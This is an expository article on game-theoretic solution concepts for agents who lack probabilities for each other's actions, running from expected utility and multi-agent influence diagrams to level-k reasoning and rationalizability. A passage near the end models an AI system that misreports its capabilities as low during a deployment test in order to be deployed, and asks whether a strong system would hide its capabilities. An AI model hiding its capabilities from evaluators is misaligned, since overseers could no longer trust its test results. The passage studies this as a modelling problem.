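# Solution concepts for several rational agents who have no probabilities for each other's actions

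## Decisions, influence diagrams and games

In game theory, a solution concept is a rule that picks out, for every game, the combinations of strategies that count as rational play. A game is any situation in which what one agent gets depends partly on what other agents do, such as firms setting prices, states threatening each other, or an applicant facing an employer. The best-known solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Game theorists need such rules because the standard theory of rational choice requires a probability for everything outside an agent's control, and the agents have no probabilities for each other's choices.

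### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers one outcome to others. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses act $A$. Under the principle of maximising expected utility, the agent should choose an act whose expected utility is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

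The sizes of the numbers matter, not just their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank them the same way, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough, and the usual way to get more information is to ask about lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone choosing a holiday destination prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions can be represented as maximising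 expected utility on such a scale.

The zero point and unit of an agent's utility scale are arbitrary, so one agent's utilities can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. If one agent gets a payoff of 5 and another gets 3, it doesn't follow that the first is better off, and the sum of 8 has no meaning.

### Influence diagrams

Suppose the walker can first listen to a forecast that is right 80% of the time. An influence diagram represents a problem like this as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows such that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Ovals are chance nodes, such as the weather and the forecast, and their probabilities depend on their parents. Rectangles are decision nodes, and an arrow into one means that the agent knows the parent's value when choosing.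 Diamonds are utility nodes, whose values are fixed functions of their parents. In the example, arrows run from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to the umbrella decision, and from both the weather and the decision to the walker's utility. No arrow runs from the weather to the decision, because the walker has to choose before knowing whether it will rain.

Each chance node comes with a conditional probability distribution (CPD), a table that gives the probability of each value of the variable for every combination of values of its parents. This is the CPD of the forecast:

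| Weather | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The decision node has no such table, because the choice is up to the walker. What the walker needs is a decision rule, which gives a probability distribution over the available actions for each thing the agent may have observed. To find the best rule, take each forecast in turn. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.48/0.56 = 6/7. Leaving the umbrella is then worth only 10/7, against 5 for taking it. After a forecast of dry weather, the probability of rain falls to 0.12/0.44 = 3/11, and leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3. The best decision rule is therefore:

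| Forecast | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Dry | 0 | 1 |

A decision rule has the same form as the CPD above, with one row for each value of the parent and probabilities that add up to 1 along each row. Koller and Milch (2001) build on this observation in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Giving a decision node a decision rule turns it into a chance node with the rule as its CPD. Once every decision node has a rule, the diagram (apart from its utilities) is an ordinary Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of any complete course of events is the product of the matching table entries. For example, the probability that the weather is dry, the forecast is for dry weather and the umbrella stays at home is 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.32. Summed over all cases, the walker's expected utility is 0.56 × 5 + 0.32 × 10 = 6, which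 is 1 more than without the forecast.

The same substitution solves problems with a sequence of decisions. Jensen and Nielsen (2013), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, describe a player in a simplified poker game who changes cards twice and then calls or folds. Starting from the last decision, the player works out the best rule for calling or folding, turns that decision node into a chance node, and then does the same for the second change of cards and finally the first.

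The opponent in this poker game also changes cards and calls or folds, but the diagram has only one decision maker, so it represents the opponent's moves as chance nodes. The CPDs of these nodes describe the strategy that the player believes the opponent follows, and someone has to supply these probabilities before the calculation can start.

### Several agents

The alternative is to treat the opponent as a decision maker too. When two agents choose without seeing each other's choice, the simplest description is a payoff table. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives one for a game of deterrence. A deterrer has threatened to retaliate if attacked, and either means it or is bluffing. An adversary decides whether to attack.

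| | Adversary attacks | Adversary does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrer follows through** | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| **Deterrer bluffs** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each row is an action of the deterrer and each column an action of the adversary. The first number in a cell is the deterrer's utility and the second is the adversary's. If the adversary attacks (left-hand column), the deterrer gets −1000 by following through and −1 by bluffing, so it should bluff. If the deterrer bluffs (bottom row), the adversary gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it should attack.

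Each comparison gives a best response, a strategy that maximises an agent's expected utility given the strategies of the others. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham remark in *Best Response and Nash Equilibrium* that picking your own action would be easy if you knew what everyone else was going to do. It is enough to have a probability for what they will do. If the adversary attacks with probability $q$, the deterrer's expected utility is $1 - 1001q$ from following through and $-q$ from bluffing. Following through is therefore the best response when $q$ is below 1/1000, and bluffing is when $q$ is above it.

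A game tree shows the order of moves and what each agent has seen, which a payoff table leaves out. Each node is a move by an agent or by chance, each branch is a possible action or event, and the payoffs are at the ends of the branches. If an agent cannot tell two of its nodes apart, they belong to the same information set, and the agent must act the same way at both.

Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) conveys this information in a more compact form. It is an influence diagram in which every decision node and every utility node belongs to a particular agent. The arrows keep their meaning, so a missing arrow into a decision node does the work of an information set. As an example, Koller and Milch imagine $n$ landowners along a new road who decide one after another what to build, each seeing only a few of the neighbouring plots. The MAID for this game grows in proportion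 to $n$, while the tree grows exponentially. (The advantage isn't universal. When different moves lead to very different continuations, a simple-minded MAID can be much larger than the tree.)

A strategy, in a MAID, consists of one agent's decision rules for all of its decisions; part of the literature says "policy" instead. A strategy profile, written $\sigma$, consists of one strategy for every agent. Since each decision rule has the form of a CPD, a full strategy profile turns the whole diagram into a Bayesian network, just as the walker's rule did. This is the induced Bayesian network, and its probabilities are

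$$P^{\sigma}(v) = \prod_{V \notin D} P(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\; \prod_{V \in D} \sigma_V(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)$$

where $v$ assigns a value to every variable, $v_V$ is the value of variable $V$, $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for the values of its parents, and $D$ is the set of decision nodes. The first product comes with the game. The second comes from the agents. An agent's expected utility under $\sigma$ is the expected sum of its own utility nodes in this network, so it depends on everybody's decision rules and not only on the agent's own.

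### The job market game

The running example from here on is a signalling game from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). In a signalling game, one agent knows something that the other does not, and takes an action that the other can see. Here, a worker is hard-working with probability 1/2 and otherwise lazy. The worker knows which, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, using an automated system that has access to the worker's education but not their temperament.

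A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy one's by 2. The firm gets 3 if it hires a hard worker and −2 if it hires a lazy one. It loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker, as a missed opportunity, and nothing if it rejects a lazy one. University does not make the worker more productive, so it can be useful to the firm only as evidence of temperament.

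| Temperament | University? | Firm's decision | Worker's utility | Firm's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Hire | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Yes | Reject | −1 | −1 |
| Hard-working | No | Hire | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Reject | 0 | −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | Hire | 3 | −2 |
| Lazy | Yes | Reject | −2 | 0 |
| Lazy | No | Hire | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | Reject | 0 | 0 |

The MAID has five nodes. Temperament is a chance node with an arrow to the worker's decision, and the worker's decision has an arrow to the firm's. No arrow runs from temperament to the firm's decision. The worker's utility node has temperament and both decisions as parents, and the firm's utility node has temperament and the firm's decision. The game tree is larger, with a chance move at the root, two nodes for the worker, four for the firm and eight endings. The firm's four nodes form two information sets,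 one for applicants who went to university and one for those who did not.

The worker has four pure strategies, or strategies without randomising: always go to university, never go, go only if hard-working, and go only if lazy. The firm also has four, since it can hire or reject after each of the two things it may observe. An agent using a mixed strategy picks one pure strategy at random at the start of the game. An agent using a behavioural strategy randomises independently at each decision, with probabilities that may depend on what the agent has observed. The worker's behavioural strategy consists of two numbers, the probability of going to university if hard-working and the probability of going if lazy.

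In this game it makes no difference whether an agent uses a mixed or a behavioural strategy. A worker who tosses a coin between "always go" and "go only if hard-working" behaves just like one who goes for certain if hard-working and with probability 1/2 if lazy. The two kinds of strategy can differ when an agent decides more than once and forgets. For example, an agent might choose left or right twice and, at the second choice, no longer know what the first one was. A mixed strategy can produce left-left half of the time and right-right the other half, but a behavioural strategy can't, because it makes the two choices independently, and independent choices that are each left half of the time will differ half of the time. Hammond and colleagues show that if an agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it did or observed earlier, then for each of its mixed strategies some behavioural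 strategy yields the same probabilities for everything in the game.

Now suppose the firm knows that the worker always goes to university, whatever their temperament. With this rule in the worker's decision node, the node becomes a chance node and the firm is left with a single-agent problem like the walker's. A degree tells the firm nothing, because lazy workers get one as surely as hard-working ones, so a graduate is still hard-working with probability 1/2. The firm's expected utilities are

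$$EU(\text{hire}) = \tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times (-2) = \tfrac12$$

$$EU(\text{reject}) = \tfrac12 \times (-1) + \tfrac12 \times 0 = -\tfrac12$$

and so it hires. Its rule for applicants without a degree can be anything at all, since none ever turn up and the rule has no effect on its expected utility. The worker, certain of a job after university, gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5. All of this took the worker's decision rule as known. In the game itself the worker chooses that rule, and which one is best depends on how the firm hires.

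## Why maximising expected utility does not settle what several agents do

A firm that doesn't know the worker's rule can't work out how to hire, and the worker has the same trouble with the firm. In the job market game, the probability of a complete course of events is

$$P^{\sigma}(t, e, h) = P(t)\;\sigma_W(e \mid t)\;\sigma_F(h \mid e)$$

where $t$ is the worker's temperament, $e$ is whether the worker goes to university and $h$ is whether the firm hires. (The formula omits the factors for the utility nodes, which are always 1 or 0.) The game comes with $P(t)$. The worker chooses $\sigma_W$. But $\sigma_F$ belongs to the firm, and the worker has no table for it.

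The same thing happens in any MAID. For agent $i$, with decision nodes $D_i$, the factors that come from the agents split into two groups:

$$\prod_{V \in D} \sigma_V(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) = \underbrace{\prod_{V \in D_i} \sigma_V(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)}_{\text{agent } i}\;\underbrace{\prod_{V \in D \setminus D_i} \sigma_V(v_V \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)}_{\text{the other agents}}$$

If there is only one agent, "maximise expected utility" is a complete instruction, because expected utility depends only on that agent's strategy. With several agents, agent $i$'s expected utility is a function $EU_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$, where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. In general, we can't determine which $\sigma_i$ maximises it without specifying $\sigma_{-i}$, just as we can't determine which $x$ between −1 and 1 maximises $xy$ without knowing whether $y$ is positive.

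The worker's best choice depends on $\sigma_F$ only through the probability $r_1$ that the firm hires a graduate and the probability $r_0$ that it hires someone without a degree. A hard-working worker expects $5r_1 - 1$ from going to university and $5r_0$ from not going, so going is better if $r_1 - r_0$ is above 1/5. A lazy worker loses 2 instead of 1 by getting the degree, so the difference must be above 2/5. If the firm hires half of the graduates and a quarter of the others, hard workers should go and lazy ones shouldn't. If the firm ignores education, neither type should go.

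Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that each participant tries to maximise a quantity but controls only some of the variables it depends on. The participants therefore face a mixture of several conflicting maximisation problems, which is not itself a maximisation problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also thought that a participant could not use statistical assumptions for the remaining variables, because the people who control them are reasoning too. They understood probability as long-run frequency, as Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) point out in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, and a choice made only once has no long-run frequency.

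### The stag hunt

The problem is easiest to see in a game where nothing is hidden and neither player moves first. Ann and Ben each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. Anyone who hunts stag alone gets 0. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the other does.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
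| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Ben hunts stag with probability $p$, Ann's expected utility is $4p$ from stag and 3 from hare. Stag is better if $p$ is above 3/4, and hare is better if it is below.

The walker could take the probability of rain from weather records, because the walker's beliefs don't affect the weather. Ann can't find $p$ this way, because Ben is in the same position as she is. He should hunt stag only if he is more than 75% sure that Ann will, so Ann needs an opinion about Ben's opinion of her, which in turn depends on his opinion of her opinion of him. Adding more levels of belief doesn't settle the matter, because two opposite sets of beliefs are consistent at every level. The hunters may each be confident that the other will hunt stag, know that the other is confident too, and hunt stag, or they may hold the corresponding beliefs about hare and hunt hare. Both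 outcomes fit the payoffs and the rationality of both hunters. Larrouy and Lecouteux use a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs, which put the threshold at 1/2, and complain that classical game theory is of little help to someone who has to play the game.

### The circle in the job market game

The firm's problem looks more like the walker's, since the firm sees some evidence before it decides. Let $x$ be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given their education. Hiring is worth $3x - 2(1-x) = 5x - 2$ and rejecting is worth $-x$, so hiring is better if $x$ is above 1/3.

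To get $x$, the firm has to know how education depends on temperament. If hard-working people go to university with probability $a$ and lazy people with probability $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$x_{\text{graduate}} = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad\qquad x_{\text{no degree}} = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

A graduate clears the 1/3 threshold if $b$ is less than $2a$. But the worker chooses $a$ and $b$, and the best choice depends on $r_1$ and $r_0$, which the firm chooses.

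The firm might try to break the circle by guessing that only hard-working people go to university. Then every graduate is worth hiring and nobody else is, so it sets $r_1 = 1$ and $r_0 = 0$. The difference is 1, which is above 2/5, so lazy people should go to university as well, and the guess would be false. If the firm instead guesses that everyone goes, it still hires graduates, but the formula gives 0/0 for applicants without a degree. Whether it is best for everyone to go depends on what the firm would do with these applicants.

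### The Bayesian reply

On another view of probability, an agent can have a probability for anything, including a choice that another person makes only once. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) treats probabilities as an agent's own degrees of belief, which show up in the bets the agent would accept. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, concluded that a player should hold a probability distribution over what the others will do, called a conjecture, and maximise expected utility given that distribution.

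Two firms with different conjectures about the worker show how this goes:

| Worker's strategy | Probability for firm A | Probability for firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to university | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Never go | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Go only if hard-working | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Go only if lazy | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Firm A thinks that a hard-working person goes to university with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a lazy one with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. It therefore believes that a graduate is hard-working with probability 6/11 and an applicant without a degree with probability 4/9. Both are above 1/3, so firm A hires everybody. Firm B's corresponding probabilities are 8/11 and 2/9, so it hires only graduates. Each firm has filled in the missing factor and maximised expected utility, and on this view neither has made a mistake.

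Kadane and Larkey argued that game theory's traditional distinctions lose much of their importance if the other players are just one more thing to be uncertain about. These are the distinctions between games for two and for more players, and between games with and without a fixed total to share out. In their view, the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly becomes more important, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones. They also criticised the search for solution concepts for blurring the line between how people should play and how they do play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, game theorists do read solution concepts both as advice and as prediction.

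Spohn took the same position more bluntly in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. He held that other people's behaviour is as much a part of the outside world as anything else, and that the "right and only way" to complete a player's decision problem is to add that player's probabilities for how the others will behave.

It isn't obvious that an agent in a game must have probabilities for the other agents' actions. To find out what somebody believes, a decision theorist offers them different options and watches what they choose. But if someone changes Ann's options in the stag hunt, Ben may change his plans in response, and Ann's choices then reveal nothing about her beliefs in the original game. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Peter Hammond avoids this problem with a device he credits to Pierpaolo Battigalli. He adds an exact copy of Ann who takes no part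 in the hunt and only bets on what Ben will do. The copy's bets affect nobody, so Ben has no reason to react to them. If the copy's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, they reveal a unique set of probabilities for Ben's actions, and Ann, who is just like the copy, should act on the same ones. This is a good argument that a consistent Ann has some value of $p$, but it doesn't help her work out what that value should be.

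### Harsanyi's objection

John Harsanyi, who had brought subjective probability into game theory in the 1960s, replied to Kadane and Larkey in the same journal. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he objected that their approach discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Solution concepts are meant to describe what it is rational to do given that expectation. Harsanyi added that they can also help a player form reasonable expectations about opponents who are not fully rational.

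The two firms show what he had in mind. Both give probability 0.1 to the strategy of going to university only if lazy. But a degree costs a lazy person 2 and a hard-working one 1. Whatever the firm does, a worker would do better by 1/2 on average to go only if hard-working instead. A firm that knows it is dealing with a rational worker should therefore have put 0 in that row. (Game theorists call the strategies that survive this kind of reasoning, repeated as far as it will go, rationalizable.)

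Harsanyi was right that some conjectures are unreasonable, but knowing that the other player is rational may rule out few conjectures. In the stag hunt it rules out none, because hunting stag and hunting hare are both rational for someone with suitable beliefs. Ann can take Ben's rationality fully into account and still have any $p$ from 0 to 1. Besides excluding foolish strategies, Harsanyi wanted a theory of how to choose the probabilities rationally, and for him that theory was a solution concept.

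Kadane and Larkey answered that no principle of Bayesian rationality determines which probabilities a player should have. In their view, whether the other players maximise expected utility, and whether they think their opponents do, are questions of fact, just as what they want is. A player should use any good evidence that the others are rational, but should not assume their rationality without such evidence. Kadane and Larkey recommended turning to fields such as cognitive psychology to predict how people decide.

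To some extent the two sides were talking about different problems. Kadane and Larkey were advising one player who faces particular people. Harsanyi was asking what rationality means in a group whose members all expect it of each other, and the advice "use your own probabilities" does not answer that question. Sugden (1991) notes that in game theory a player must treat an opponent's acts as states of nature, like the weather, while also recognising that the opponent is rational in the same way as the player. Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley, quoted by Larrouy and Lecouteux, concluded that the players' probabilities for each other's acts must be "the central unknowns of the theory". Many games become trivial if the theorist simply assumes these probabilities.

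Robert Aumann sided with Harsanyi and proposed building the players' trust in each other's rationality into a probability distribution they all share. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that the theorist begins with a combination of strategies and then constructs beliefs that would justify it, which does not help a player who is still deciding. In *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, Lecouteux (2018) goes further and argues that these probabilities are mathematical artefacts that no player holds.

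### Harsanyi's types

If the players' beliefs are unknowns, a theory of games needs a model of where they come from, and that model must end the regress of beliefs about beliefs. The oldest such model is Harsanyi's, from 1967–68. He designed it for games of incomplete information, in which the players are unsure of each other's payoffs and beliefs.

Harsanyi packed everything private about an agent into a single variable, the agent's type. The worker's temperament is a simple example. As Gal and Pfeffer (2008) explain in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, an agent $i$ of type $t_i$ has a probability distribution $p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ over the types of the others and chooses a distribution $\tau$ over its own actions that maximises

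$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i) \sum_{c} \tau(c_i) \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(c_j \mid t_j)\; u_i(c, t)$$

where $c$ lists everybody's actions, $t$ lists everybody's types, and $u_i$ is the agent's utility. Since a type includes beliefs about other types, which include beliefs in their turn, a finite list of types can stand for an endless hierarchy of opinions. Nobody has to write the hierarchy out.

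The usual version of the model assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probability distribution over types and their beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type. This is a strong assumption because it rules out disagreement between agents with the same information.

Even with a common prior, the formula still contains the factors $\sigma_j(c_j \mid t_j)$, which describe what each type of each other agent would do. In Harsanyi's model, chance picks the agents' types but not their strategies, so the prior doesn't determine how each type will act. Harsanyi used an equilibrium to determine that. The job market game already has types and a common prior of 1/2, but the firm still doesn't know $a$ and $b$.

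Peter Hammond expanded the type to include separate components for an agent's preferences, beliefs and way of breaking ties, which together determine what the agent does. But the beliefs have to cover the other agents' types, including their beliefs, and Hammond accepts the resulting circularity or infinite regress as an inevitable part of game theory.

### Level-k reasoning

Behavioural economists often end the regress by limiting how far each player reasons instead. In level-k models, a level-0 player follows a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, without reasoning about the others. A level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0 and plays a best response to them. A level-2 player assumes they are at level 1 and does the same, and so on. Each player above level 0 thinks the others reason exactly one step less, so every calculation ends after a finite number of steps, without assuming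 an equilibrium.

The players' choices can depend entirely on level 0. If a level-0 hunter tosses a fair coin, stag has probability 1/2, which is below the 3/4 needed to make hunting stag worthwhile. The level-1 hunter therefore hunts hare, and so does everyone at higher levels. If a level-0 hunter instead hunts stag 80% of the time, everyone from level 1 upwards hunts stag. The payoffs are the same in both cases. The modeller has supplied the missing probability, and needs some evidence about how unreflective people behave to justify it.

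Larrouy and Lecouteux propose a psychological account that doesn't need a level 0. Ann predicts Ben by imagining herself in his place and asking what she would do there. That depends on what Ben believes about her, so she also imagines Ben imagining her, and adjusts all these beliefs until they agree. The regress ends when going further up the hierarchy only repeats the beliefs she already has. But many sets of beliefs pass this test, including those in which both players expect stag and those in which both expect hare.

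### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer combine fixed rules with equilibrium in a single diagram. A network of influence diagrams is a graph whose nodes are MAIDs, called blocks, each representing one way of seeing the game. Inside a block, a chance node gives an agent's probabilities for which block another agent is using to make a decision. In some blocks, a chance node with a fixed CPD replaces the other agent's decision node, so that agent plays, in Gal and Pfeffer's words, "like an automaton".

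Their main example concerns two baseball managers who choose at the same moment. One decides whether to send a runner to steal a base, and the other whether to order a pitch-out, which makes it easier to catch the runner. Experts have publicly recommended the steal and the pitch-out, and a manager who follows the advice can blame them if it goes wrong. The pitching manager believes that the opponent will follow the experts with probability 0.7 and will otherwise work out a best response. The missing probability of a steal is then

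$$0.7 + 0.3s$$

where $s$ is the probability that a calculating opponent would steal. The automaton block has supplied 0.7 of the answer, but $s$ is still unknown. To find it, Gal and Pfeffer convert the whole network into one large MAID and look for a Nash equilibrium.

How much a custom helps depends on how sure each agent is that the other follows it. Suppose that each stag hunter is 80% sure that the other follows a local custom of hunting stag. The probability that the other hunts stag is then at least 0.8, whatever a partner who calculates instead of following the custom would do, so each hunter does best to hunt stag. If the figure is 70%, stag is the better choice only if a calculating partner hunts it with probability above 1/6, and each hunter must again reason about the other's reasoning.

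The network can also represent a chain of reasoning like that of level-k models. Gal and Pfeffer built one to play rock-paper-scissors against other programs. It starts by predicting the opponent's next move from their past moves, say rock. An opponent who follows the pattern will play rock, which paper beats. An opponent who expects paper will play scissors, and one who expects the program to counter scissors with rock will play paper. With only three moves, the chain then repeats, so Gal and Pfeffer could stop there. Their program estimated how likely the opponent was to be reasoning in each of these ways and played a best response to the mixture.

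Gal and Pfeffer's program beat the ten leading programs from an earlier competition, playing ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each. The winner of that competition normally switches to equilibrium play when it is losing, which would have protected it, but Gal and Pfeffer turned this feature off to test whether their program learned how the winner reasoned. They also limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history, while their own program used only four. The result is good evidence that modelling an opponent's reasoning can help. But the program got its probabilities from thousands of rounds against the same opponent, and players who meet only once have no such record.

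A network of influence diagrams may also contain a cycle, in which the two managers' blocks refer to each other. This represents "I think that you think that I think" without end, and here again an equilibrium, rather than an automaton, determines what each manager does. In principle these networks can represent the same situations as Harsanyi's games with types, sometimes with an exponentially smaller diagram.

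Scholars disagree about whether a common prior is necessary. Gal and Pfeffer say it isn't, and give an example in which one manager is sure that the runner is slow and thinks the other manager probably believes the runner is fast. But Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, list a common prior over types among the approach's assumptions. Both views may be partly right, because the managers can disagree about the runner, but all their disagreements appear in one network, which Gal and Pfeffer solve as a single game.

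### Agents who think they are in different games

Foxabbott and colleagues drop the common prior. In an incomplete-information MAID, each agent has probabilities over "subjective MAIDs". A subjective MAID consists of a game and a description of what every agent in that game believes, again in terms of subjective MAIDs. An agent can be wrong about the rules and about what the others think the rules are.

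In their example, a human tests an AI system and decides whether to deploy it. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the true capabilities and is testing for honesty. For the human, deploying an honest system is worth 1, deploying a dishonest one −5, and not deploying 0. The system mistakenly believes this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It thinks the human sees only the report, and gets 1 from deploying a weak system and −5 from deploying a strong one. It also thinks the human shares this view of the game.

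No common prior could produce these beliefs. The system gives the true game probability 0, so a prior that produced its beliefs would have to do the same, and then the human could not believe in the true game either.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists if the game is finite and the agents have perfect recall, but they think it is the wrong solution here. In one equilibrium, the system always reports low capabilities, and the human's strategy is to act at random in the imaginary capabilities test. This doesn't lower the human's expected utility, because the human knows the test isn't taking place. But the system believes the test is real and the human is rational, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour.

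Foxabbott and colleagues propose a finite hierarchy. At depth 0, an agent takes everybody else's strategy as fixed and solves an ordinary single-agent problem. Its solution becomes the fixed strategy at the next depth, and so on up to the real game. In their example, a system reports its capabilities to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. They assume that the system thinks the human expects a truthful report. A human who expected this, and who cared about capabilities, would deploy after a report of low capabilities and refuse after a report of high ones, so the system always reports low. The real human foresees this, compares the report with the true capabilities, and deploys only if they match. A system with high capabilities therefore reports low ones and expects to be deployed, but the human refuses to deploy it.

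As in level-k reasoning, the result depends heavily on what the modeller assumes at the lowest level. Suppose the system thought that the human expected a low report in every case. A low report would then be no evidence about the system's capabilities, and the imagined human would deploy after hearing one, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 is better than 0. The assumption does not determine what this human would do after a high report, because the human never expects one, so it is unclear whether a strong system would have any reason to hide its capabilities.

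## What agents can conclude without probabilities for each other's actions

A level-k player needs an assumption about how unreflective people behave, and a different assumption can lead to the opposite choice. Without such an assumption, an agent can still sometimes see that one of its strategies is bad whatever the others do, or that another agent has no good reason to act in a certain way. If this doesn't settle what to do, the agent can follow a more cautious rule that needs no probabilities instead of maximising expected utility.

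### Dominance

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the agent a higher expected utility whatever the other agents do. In symbols, $\tau_i$ strictly dominates $\sigma_i$ if

$$EU_i(\tau_i, \sigma_{-i}) > EU_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } \sigma_{-i}$$

A strictly dominated strategy is not a best response to any conjecture, so a rational agent never uses one. In the job market game, a firm gets 1/2 from hiring everyone and −1/2 from rejecting everyone, no matter who goes to university, so a rational firm won't reject everyone.

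Agents who expect each other to avoid dominated strategies can delete these strategies and then check whether any others are dominated in the smaller game. This procedure, called iterated deletion, leads to a single outcome in the following game. Ann chooses a row, Ben chooses a column, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |
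| **Middle** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Neither top nor middle alone dominates bottom, but tossing a coin between them does, because it gives Ann an expected 1.5, 1.5 and 3 in the three columns, against 1, 1 and 2 from bottom. So she won't choose bottom. Ben's only reason to choose right was the 4 he would get if Ann chose bottom. Against top and middle, right gives him 0 and left gives him 1 or 3, so he won't choose right. Ann then can't get 6 from top, and middle is better for her in both remaining columns, so she chooses middle. Ben expects this and chooses left.

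Neither player needed probabilities for the other's actions, but each step relies on more beliefs about the other player than the one before. Ann avoids bottom because she is rational. Ben avoids right because he believes that Ann is rational. Ann chooses middle because she believes that Ben is rational and that he believes she is rational. Ben chooses left because he believes that Ann is rational and holds these beliefs about him. Without her beliefs about Ben, Ann might choose top, which would be better for her if she thought that Ben would choose right with probability above 1/3 and otherwise left.

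In many games deletion leaves agents with more than one strategy. In the job market game it removes one strategy for each agent, "go only if lazy" for the worker and "reject everyone" for the firm, and leaves each with three. In the stag hunt it removes nothing.

### Rationalizability

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows from the agents' rationality and nothing else. Bernheim assumed that each agent has a conjecture about the others and maximises expected utility given that conjecture. He also assumed that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (Common belief, in which the agents are certain of these things but could be wrong, is enough for the same conclusions.)

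A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a conjecture that gives positive probability only to strategies the others could justify in the same way, and so on without end. According to Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, Tan and Werlang (1984) and Bernheim (1985) proved that the rationalizable strategies are exactly those compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

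With two players, the rationalizable strategies are the ones that survive iterated deletion. With three or more, Bernheim's definition can exclude more strategies, because he requires each agent to treat the others' choices as independent of each other. Suppose Cara, a trader, is deciding what to bring to Ann and Ben's hunt. Stag equipment earns her 8 if both hunt stag, hare equipment earns her 8 if both hunt hare, and a mixed load earns her 4 if both hunt the same animal. If they hunt different animals, she earns nothing from any of these. Staying at home earns her 3 whatever they do.

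If Cara is sure that Ann and Ben will do the same thing, and thinks stag and hare equally likely, the mixed load is worth 4 and no other choice is better. Suppose instead that she thinks they choose independently, hunting stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The mixed load is then at least as good as both specialised loads only if $pq = (1-p)(1-q)$, that is, if $q = 1 - p$. In that case the probability that the hunters do the same thing is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2, so the mixed load is worth at most 2 and Cara should stay at home. The mixed load therefore survives deletion but is not rationalizable in Bernheim's sense.

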